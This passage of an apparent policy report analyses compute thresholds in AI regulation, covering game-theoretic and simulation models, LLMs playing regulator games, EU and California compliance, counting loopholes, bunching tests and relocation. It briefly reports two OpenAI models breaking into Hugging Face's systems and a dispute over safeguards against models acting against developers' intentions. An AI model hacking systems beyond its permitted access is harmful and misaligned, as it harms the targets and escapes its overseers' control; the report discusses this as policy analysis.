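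Two of six simulated runs show this cycle. In three others, users never adopt the technology. In the remaining run, all three groups cooperate until regulators find it more profitable to stop enforcing. An agency that depended on fines would have the same weakness, because it would lose money whenever companies complied.

The second remedy is to publish regulators' records, so that users can refuse to adopt AI when the regulator has a bad reputation. A lax regulator then saves 0.5 units but loses the 4 it would have gained from adoption. If more than an eighth of users behave this way, the regulator does better by enforcing the rules even when every developer complies, so trust, compliance and enforcement can last.

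This fails if enforcement is too expensive, as in a second set of simulations where it costs 5 units, more than the regulator's benefit from adoption. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for frontier AI, because evaluators need a lot of hardware and must compete with developers for experts.

The second remedy also assumes that regulators gain when users adopt AI and that users can tell good regulators from bad ones. This might describe private auditors competing for business, but it does not fit the European Commission, whose budget does not depend on how many people use AI. The finding about punishment is more relevant to compute rules, because even a very large maximum fine will have little effect if the agency responsible lacks the money or motivation to investigate.

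### Users who check and journalists who investigate

In the three-population model, trusting an AI system means adopting it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead defines trust as checking less often. Users and developers meet repeatedly, and each check lowers the user's payoff. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others check every time and leave after a bad experience. A fourth group checks until it has seen several safe rounds in a row, then checks only occasionally. A fifth rarely checks again after a series of unsafe rounds. The model treats regulation as a fixed penalty for unsafe products rather than as a player.

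Checking by users can give a developer reason to make its product safe, even without a fine. Suppose that a developer earns 4 units a round when a user adopts its product, that safety costs 0.5 a round and that the relationship can last ten rounds. A safe product earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe product earns 4 in the first round, but a user who checks will then leave, so the developer averages only 0.4 a round over the ten rounds. If the user never checks, the unsafe product earns 4 every round, and only a penalty above 0.5 makes safety worthwhile.

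Once most products are safe, users who skip safety checks earn more than those who make them, so others stop checking too. Unsafe products then become profitable again if the penalty is too small. Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that is widely adopted, and safe AI that is widely adopted. Safe AI is widely adopted only if the penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety and checks are cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally.

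Journalists could do some of the checking. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth population of commentators, who can pay to investigate either developers or regulators. If a commentator exposes an unsafe product, users who follow the advice do not adopt it and the developer earns nothing. Complying is then more profitable than violating, even if no regulator enforces the rules, as long as safety costs less than the product earns. Balabanova and colleagues call this a "soft" form of regulation. Its weakness is that good investigations cost money, while commentators who guess will sometimes be right without spending any.

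These checks work better for product safety than for compute, because users can test a model's answers but cannot see how many operations its training took. To check compliance with compute rules, users and journalists would have to rely mostly on what developers publish or their staff leak.

### Language models in the players' roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had large language models (LLMs) play the roles of user, developer and regulator. In each game, the same model played all three roles, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. The payoffs, including the reward for catching violators, came from Alalawi and colleagues' work. The players could not communicate, and each game lasted either one round or ten.

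GPT-4o and Mistral Large players reacted in opposite ways when users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation. In single-round games without published records, GPT-4o users mostly refused to adopt the technology. With reputation information, GPT-4o players became more trusting and more compliant. Mistral Large players mostly cooperated without this information, but once they had it, users stopped adopting the technology, developers violated the rules and regulators did not enforce them.

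In the ten-round games, GPT-4o developers and regulators cooperated at first, then less and less. Cooperation among Mistral Large players dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave players personalities, such as a risk-averse user, an aggressive developer or a strict regulator. Most of these games ended with no adoption, no compliance and no enforcement. Balabanova and colleagues ran single-round tests with the same two models and added a commentator as a fourth player.

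These results are weak evidence about how companies will behave. If switching language models can reverse the effect of publishing regulators' records, the outcome depends at least as much on the model's training as on the game's incentives. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the players may be drawing on what their training data contained about real users and regulators. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The tests are more informative about how AI systems might act if governments or companies used them to help make regulatory decisions.

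### How a weak rule can lower safety

Many companies build products on top of a model that another company has trained. A rule for one of them can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general developer that trains a model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular market, such as medicine. The game has four steps:

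1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the general developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The general developer builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist adapts the model, can make it safer, and sells it.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25 and the final level is 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

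Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the general developer. The general developer can do no safety work itself, because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. Doing all the work costs the specialist about 0.240, just under its revenue of 0.245, so it stays in business. The general developer earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875. The rule reduces the final safety level from 0.50 to 0.49.

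Without the rule, the general developer would be worse off if it added nothing, because the specialist would raise safety only to 0.25 and the general developer's share of the revenue would be 0.125.

The reduction can be larger. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so a requirement of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. If the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined profit under the 0.49 rule, the general developer gets about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

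A stricter rule avoids the problem, because a minimum at or above 0.50, the level the companies would reach without regulation, cannot lower safety. Regulating both companies can work better still. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the final safety level is 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25.

The companies could not achieve this with a promise, because once the general developer has reached 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding 0.25 and stopping there. The law prevents the specialist from stopping there, so the general developer can invest without fear of being taken advantage of. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

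They also simulated 49,686 games in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and found both effects again. But the model does not measure any existing law, as Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East. It also assumes that companies either meet the minimum or abandon the product, so they cannot conceal a breach or move abroad.

Compute thresholds mainly affect general developers, because adapting a model usually takes far less compute than training it. Rules of this kind do not backfire in this game. In an example with three specialists, a minimum for the general developer alone slightly improved the safety of all three products. The risk of backfiring would be greater if a government replaced its compute threshold with weak rules covering only particular uses of AI.

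### Firms that learn where the limit lies

A compute threshold is an exact number, so a developer can plan a training run that finishes just below it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) examines whether precise rules encourage this. It uses an agent-based simulation, in which many simulated firms each follow simple instructions and their interactions produce the overall pattern.

Each market has 80 firms, and each run lasts 240 periods. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, which range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable and copy successful competitors. Consumers choose among firms based on price, quality, reputation and apparent risk. The legal limit starts at 0.58 on a scale of risk, and He counts the share of firms that fall below it by no more than 0.045. The results are averages over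 the last 30% of each run, with 30 runs for each kind of rule.

| Rules | Share of firms just below the limit | Same share as measured by the regulator | Consumer harm | Share of firms over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0.223 |
| Precise, machine-readable and fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| Precise, updated when harm or clustering rises | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
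| Precise, with anti-gaming measures | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.211 |

Precise rules raised the share of firms just below the limit from 0.367 to 0.411. The increase looked almost three times as large to the regulator, because precise rules also made its measurements more accurate and revealed clustering it had previously missed. A real agency could easily overestimate the effect of a clearer threshold in the same way.

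Updating the rules reduced harm a little but had no clear effect on clustering, since firms gathered below the new limit. With the same expected number of audits, the anti-gaming design made audits less predictable and added a review for firms that showed signs of causing harm, even if they were below the limit. Compared with fixed precise rules, it cut the share of firms just below the limit by 0.032 and consumer harm by 0.025. In a smaller set of runs, most of the reduction in harm disappeared when He removed the review, while removing the unpredictable audits made little difference. The European Commission's power to designate models below the EU threshold is a similar safeguard.

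The data are synthetic. The simulation uses assumed costs, profits and harms instead of estimates from real firms, and the paper claims only that such a mechanism is possible. Part of the result follows from the assumptions, because firms in the simulation copy each other more readily when rules are precise. Making only the regulator's measurements more precise gave a share of 0.376, close to the figure for vague rules. The anti-gaming design reduced clustering when "just below" was defined as a band of 0.045, but not when the band was 0.080.

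He also assumes that strategies close to the limit are more harmful than cautious ones. This may not hold for training compute if Heim and Koessler are right that smaller training runs generally produce less risky models. Only data on real training runs can show whether developers cluster below a threshold.

### Relocation and rival governments

These models leave out much of what makes compute rules distinctive. None includes the supply of chips, so they are of little use for studying export controls. They also assume many similar firms, with 100 developers in Alalawi and colleagues' model and 80 in He's. But only a few companies train frontier models, and a decision by one of them can change the whole market.

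The largest gap in these models is that developers face a single set of rules and cannot leave. Alalawi and colleagues say that future work should let companies relocate to escape burdensome regulation and include competition between regulatory blocs. They propose modelling each bloc as an island loosely connected to the others. Developers could move to an island with more favourable rules, and regulators could copy islands that were doing better. Buscemi and colleagues also list relocation among the omissions from their study. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for evolutionary models tailored to AI. As of December 2026, no published evolutionary or agent-based model of AI regulation appears to have added relocation or rival blocs.

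The closest substitute is the game by Lancieri and colleagues, which has several governments but no numbers. In its international version, a company can share the profits of relocating with the country that receives it, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules light. Governments may also come to see AI as a contest that only one country can win. Each then adopts policies to get ahead and others retaliate, which can end in isolation. The game explains why a country might become a haven for developers, but it can't be used to predict how many would move there.

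Adding relocation to the three-population model suggests how much it could matter. Suppose that developers can move to a country with no enforcement, at a cost of m, and still sell to users at home. They will comply only if c is smaller than both u × x × z and m. If complying costs 0.5 and moving costs 0.3, no punishment at home will make developers comply, and a harsher one only drives more of them abroad. If the rule instead applies to anyone selling in the home market, as in the EU, the original condition applies again, as long as the regulator can detect and punish violations by companies based abroad.

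## Complying with thresholds and staying below them

Most large Western AI companies have chosen to comply with training thresholds. Meta and xAI have rejected parts of the EU's system but have stayed in the European market. There is no documented case of a developer training a smaller model to stay below a threshold, although the public data are too poor to rule it out.

### Signing the EU's Code of Practice

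The AI Act describes the duties of model providers in broad terms, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice with practical ways to fulfil them. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk, which usually means models above the 10^25 threshold.

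According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the code can prove that it obeys the act by following the code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies get when they prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. In the deterrence condition, signing lowers both the cost of complying and the expected penalty for mistakes.

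Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including these seven companies and Anthropic, plus xAI as a partial signatory. The Commission does not explain why the list is shorter.

Many of the signatories are small firms that have probably never trained a model near 10^25 FLOP. The safety chapter does not apply to them, so signing places little burden on them and is no evidence of how they would respond to the threshold. The large developers had more at stake, but they had several reasons to sign. Europe is a big market, they were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, and refusing could have hurt their reputation. The signatures do not show which reason mattered most.

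Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still comply with the act, but it will have to prove its compliance in some other way, probably under closer scrutiny.

Suppose a company that refuses to sign the code saves $5 million a year by ignoring its extra measures, but raises its annual chance of a $900 million fine by one percentage point. The expected loss is $9 million a year, so refusing makes sense only if the company gains at least $4 million a year in some other way. One such gain could be influence on later rules. Meta announced its refusal publicly while the US government was also criticising the code and accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta may also have thought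 a fine was unlikely.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In a statement carried by The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions overreach. The company must now show by other means that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties.

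This choice suggests that xAI found other duties more burdensome than the systemic-risk duties, which depend on compute. A copyright policy can restrict the text a company trains on, which may cost far more than writing safety reports.

The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list either. The code is voluntary, so their absence is not evidence that they have broken the law.

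### Safety frameworks under SB 53

California's SB 53 lets developers write many of their own safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them because they have most of the technical expertise. Public bodies check the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policy. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the law sets no specific standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

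For the leading developers, the extra work of complying was mostly adapting documents and procedures they already had. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first voluntary safety frameworks in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

The industry also helped make the law easier to obey. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 and gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. The Assembly analysis describes changes that answered opponents' objections, including the exclusion of models below the compute threshold. High compliance with SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that developers would comply with a stricter rule they had not helped shape.

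A developer can still break SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done this when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

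The dispute points to a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. A vague framework is easier to defend than a detailed one, which gives critics more promises to hold the developer to. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, according to the law firm Steptoe. No penalty under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models appears to be on public record as of early December 2026. Developers may be complying, regulators may not have found violations, or enforcement may have barely begun.

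The 10^26 threshold may also have left a serious incident outside the law. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to another California Assembly analysis. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the compute threshold alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

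California may soon require more of developers. Under recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Two recently signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. Outside checks would raise both the cost of complying and the probability of detection, so they would be a better test of developers' willingness to comply than SB 53 has been so far.

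Other states have followed California's approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so a developer can probably reuse much of its paperwork in all three states.

### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs vary widely and mostly concern companies other than frontier developers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance with the AI Act, and another estimate that compliance could add up to 17% to development costs.

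For a frontier developer that spends $500 million training a model, 17% is $85 million, well over a hundred times €400,000. With the hypothetical maximum fine of $900 million used earlier, the developer would comply at the lower cost even if its chance of being caught was about one in 2,000, but at the higher cost only if the chance was above 9.4%.

Neither figure is a good estimate for these companies. Both come from 2021 work on the draft act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, before the act had any duties for general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, publicised the €400,000 figure, and its parent organisation receives funding from technology companies. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's own cost study replied that 17% was an upper limit for companies that didn't already have suitable procedures.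 A percentage is also a poor guide because the duties are largely testing and documentation, and a model that costs ten times as much to train doesn't need ten times as much paperwork.

Others who comment on costs have interests too. The Commission says signing the code reduces the burden, but it is promoting its own scheme. Meta had a reason to stress the burden when it explained its refusal to sign. Steptoe calls the implications of SB 53 for developers "substantial", but it sells legal advice.

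Developers' behaviour may be better evidence. McCandlish said that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, even though this would probably bring more of its models under regulation. A company would be unlikely to propose this if it found the existing duties very expensive. It might still gain if the change burdened its rivals more, but McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

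### What counts towards the total

Whether a model exceeds a threshold depends on which computation the law counts, and Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for this. Public estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They leave out test runs and everything after pre-training.

The AI Act counts computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (AI-generated training material). A hypothetical developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 10^24 for fine-tuning and 2 × 10^24 for synthetic data. An outside estimate based only on pre-training would put the model 20% below the EU threshold, but its legal total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% above the threshold.

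The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow providers to estimate their compute with an error of up to 30% if they document their method. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies another firm's model as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Few companies adapting a model for their own customers will come close to that, so the duties usually stay with the original developer.

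SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for later changes to its model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers or actions), but the statute doesn't mention synthetic data. It is also unclear how the law applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. If the original training run counts towards that company's total, a start-up could become a "frontier developer" with a small amount of fine-tuning. Otherwise, it would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself.

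The California Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and recommend updates. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold gives developers good advance notice, but outsiders have difficulty verifying who crosses it because developers usually keep their compute totals secret.

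### Activities outside the count

Some activities make a model more capable without adding much to the compute counted under the law. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four kinds under the AI Act and the now revoked US Executive Order 14110. The table gives the paper's estimates and proposed fixes.

| Activity | What it involves | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
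|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training of an existing model on specially prepared data | Improves performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Training a model with the help of an existing one, for example by imitating its outputs | Can reduce the training compute needed up to about tenfold | Allow for a saving of up to tenfold when calculating the total |
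| Model expansion | Enlarging a trained model and training it further | Saves 20% to 76% of training compute | Count the expansion and allow for the saving |
| More inference compute | Using more computation each time the finished model does a task | An increase of 100 to 1,000 times can usually replace about 99% of training compute | Take inference compute into account |

Current law has closed part of the fine-tuning gap left by the executive order, which did not say whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and California both count a developer's fine-tuning of its own model, however small the amount. This is stricter than the proposed 15% rule, which would have created a second threshold for developers to stay under.

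Model reuse is harder for regulators to address. Under the proposed fix, a regulator could treat a reused model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train as if it had taken up to 2 × 10^25, which would put it above the EU threshold. But a tenfold saving is the upper limit, and assuming it for every reused model would cover many that had saved much less. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which helps when a developer uses an existing model to produce training data. Pistillo and Villalobos find it unclear whether the existing model's own training should also count if that model was below the threshold.

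The range of estimated savings from model expansion is also too wide to determine, in many cases, whether training from scratch would have crossed a threshold. For example, an expanded model might have used a total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If expansion saved 20%, training the same model from scratch would have taken 5 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. If it saved 76%, training from scratch would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25, well above it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings, and they call for more research.

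Inference is the computation a finished model performs when people use it. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and chooses the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing thresholds don't account for this. In Ansari's example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single attempt might take only 10^24 if it could do more work on each question. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that multiplying inference compute by 100,000 to 1,000,000 can replace 99.9% to 99.99% of training compute.

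However, avoiding a threshold this way could be very expensive, because a developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Raising the cost of each answer at least a hundredfold for millions of users just to avoid filing reports would make little sense. The approach would be more attractive to a developer that used the model for a few valuable tasks or faced a ban. Counting inference toward a threshold would be difficult, because the developer doesn't know before training how much computation users will want.

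Developers have good commercial reasons for all these activities, so engaging in them is not evidence of avoidance. Yew and colleagues discuss "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Their examples include a 2001 Chrysler car whose wheel spacing made it a "light truck" under US environmental rules, which were stricter for passenger cars. They found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, but they wrote before most of the act applied.

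### Looking for models just below a threshold

Economists can detect such behaviour without knowing anyone's motives. If people change their conduct to stay under a limit, an unusually large number of cases should appear just below it. Tax researchers call this bunching, and use it to study whether people hold down their reported income to avoid a higher tax rate. The same test could show whether compute thresholds affect the size of training runs.

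A researcher would begin by sorting models into narrow ranges of training compute and counting the models in each range. The next step is to fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the ranges close to the threshold. The curve gives an estimate of how many models would have been near the threshold without the rule. The excess is

excess = observed number just below the threshold − predicted number

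In a hypothetical example, the curve predicts three models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the researcher finds nine. If the prediction is right, nine or more would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Finding five would be weak evidence, because five or more would appear about 18% of the time. A gap just above 10^25 FLOP would strengthen the case, since it would suggest that developers had reduced runs that would otherwise have crossed the threshold.

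The researcher should also look for models bunched at amounts of compute that no law uses, such as 3 × 10^25. Bunching there would suggest a technical cause, such as a popular size of computing cluster. It would also help to compare models planned before and after the rule, and developers that sell in Europe with those that don't.

There are few models to study. Pistillo and Villalobos reported that about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none was known to exceed 10^26. Developers also tend to pass quickly through the range just below a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year until May 2024. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the compute used in a developer's largest training run would rise from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks.

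Inaccurate estimates are an even greater problem. Suppose that outside estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction (the errors in the logarithm of compute are normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the logarithm of two). Only about 13% of the models whose true compute is in the middle of the 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 range would then have estimates within that range. The six extra models in the example would add, on average, less than one to the observed number, and the test would probably miss them.

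Estimates for recent models are at least this uncertain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, repeats AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that training took around 10^27 FLOP, but adds that reliable compute estimates for recent models were not available. After a commentator described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model, Anthropic said that it was not one and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction published by Willison (2025).

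Regulators could test better for bunching below the threshold, but developers automatically notify the Commission only about models above 10^25 FLOP, and the test also needs training compute totals for models below it. The AI Act requires most providers of smaller general-purpose models to document their training compute and supply the figure on request, so the Commission could collect the missing data. But a cluster just below the threshold could reflect false reports as well as smaller training runs. To distinguish evasion from avoidance, the Commission would need to check some totals against chip records or electricity use.

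He found clustering among simulated firms, but apparently no one had published a bunching test of real AI models at either threshold as of December 2026.

### Below 10^26 because of better algorithms

Even with a clear count of the models below a threshold, we would not know why they were there. For example, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Many used considerably less. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

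A participant in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. A narrower definition of training therefore does not explain the low totals. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that models in the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations each. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov halved the estimate of the chips involved and changed several assumptions about how efficiently they ran. Nesov also pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26.

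Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Pistillo and colleagues cite research which found that algorithmic progress in language models was worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match an earlier model with a tenth of the compute after about two and a half years. A level of ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden introduced the first threshold, would have taken about 10^25 by spring 2026. Many capable models would therefore have fallen below the threshold without any developer trying to avoid it.

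Kaplan's disclosure may mean that algorithms are improving faster than outsiders thought. Epoch AI, a research group, uses data on models' capabilities and training compute to estimate how much improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. If the compute figures for the newest models are too high, such an estimate will overstate the contribution of compute and understate that of software.

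Anthropic is unlikely to have kept its compute totals low to avoid regulation. It signed the EU's code, and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would still be far above the EU threshold. Keeping that model below 10^26 FLOP would avoid only the additional duties in California and later New York, and Anthropic already has an SB 53 framework. A company trying to minimise its duties would also be unlikely to aim "considerably" below 10^26, since it could use more compute without crossing the threshold. And Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold, which would remove any advantage it had gained by staying below it.

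Another developer could still be limiting its training runs to avoid the law. A more suspicious pattern would be a series of models just below 10^26 from a company that had no EU duties, could have trained larger models and had begun improving more slowly than its rivals. Internal documents showing that the company chose the size of its training runs because of the law would be even stronger evidence.

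Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring many of these models back under regulation, but if algorithms keep improving at the nine-month rate, it would offset only about two and a half years of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Such a limit would automatically account for better pre-training algorithms. Kaplan welcomes cooperation on shared measures but warns that loss is easy to manipulate and doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Developers could respond by doing more of their training with reinforcement learning.

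## Moving a developer, its chips or its products to another country

A developer that objects to a rule can also try to avoid it by moving its headquarters, its training, or its staff and model weights (the trained parameters, stored as a file) to another country. Or it can stop selling in the country that made the rule. Each option works only against some rules, depending on what makes the rule apply, and the costs differ greatly.

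| What moves | Rules it may avoid | Rules that still apply | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Rules based on a company's nationality | Rules on sales, training sites and chips | New tax, banking and stock-market arrangements |
| Staff and model weights | Rules on where development happens, such as part of New York's RAISE Act | Rules on sales; any export control on weights | Employees who refuse to move; months of disruption |
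| Training sites | Rules on training within a territory, possibly including EU copyright law | The AI Act's systemic-risk duties; chip export controls | Data centres, chips and electricity in the new country |
| Product markets | Rules on sales, such as the AI Act | Rules on training and chips | The profit from that market |

A developer can free itself from the AI Act only by leaving the EU market, which is expensive. Suppose the developer from the earlier examples, with $30 billion in turnover, makes a profit of $1.5 billion a year in the EU. It would give up that profit to save $20 million in compliance costs.

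A rule on training sites is cheaper to avoid, because the developer can move training abroad without moving its headquarters or customers. Even so, moving is worthwhile only if it costs less than the developer expects to save and the new location has enough chips.

### Where the chips are and who runs them

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped the AI chips that customers can rent from public clouds. In October 2023 they listed the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) of three American and three Chinese providers and recorded which Nvidia chips each offered. Of 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 had AI chips. China had 27 of these and the United States 22, but the American regions had better chips. Only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training.

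The census counted regions rather than chips, and it left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. Ten experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, so a count of chips would probably show even greater concentration. But the data are now three years old and cannot show where a developer could train today.

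A government may have authority over its own companies even when they run data centres abroad, so who operates a data centre matters as well as where it is. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied who operates data centres outside the United States. They used an AI search tool to look for "sovereign compute" projects in 193 countries and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

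US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, which made up 5% of the value, though Richardson and colleagues warn that public data on Chinese investment are poor.

They then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over. They took an estimate from Synergy Research Group that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and assumed that US companies run 48% of the rest:

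0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 76% figure is very rough. It treats money invested as a measure of computing capacity, and Synergy's estimate covers hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies use. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the value in their sample, and the calculation counts none of that as American. If US companies run about 75% of that value, as they do of the rest, the total rises to 88.5%. Counting any missing Chinese projects would lower it.

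A government's authority over an operator is also weaker than its control over a site. A developer that moves its training from Virginia to an Amazon data centre in Ireland leaves US territory but still depends on a US company. The US government could order Amazon to keep records of the run or refuse to host it, but the Irish government might object. If the developer chooses a local operator, it will probably still need American technology. All the AI projects for which Richardson and colleagues found chip information used US-designed chips.

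### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026) makes the most detailed case that relocation would fail. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, considers a company that wants to free itself from the US government's power over it. The argument has five premises:

1. The company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it.
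2. It could not do this secretly.
3. The president could block the move under existing law, without asking Congress.
4. A company that left its American assets behind would lose its place at the frontier.
5. The government would want to stop it.

**A complete move.** Redwood's essay *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* rules out moving a company to Europe while still using American data centres, because the US government would keep its leverage. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the essay objected that such a move was possible. The political analyst Anton Leicht agrees with the essay. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (March 2026), he expects the government to restrict a departed company's access to computing power in the United States.

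But a company that only wants to avoid one compute rule does not need complete independence. If a US law applied only to training done in the United States, the company could train in Canada and keep its American headquarters, bank accounts and investors. Redwood's argument applies to this kind of move only if the government decides to block it too.

The premise that a move would be hard to keep secret is hard to dispute, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate it. Redwood notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would have to move millions.

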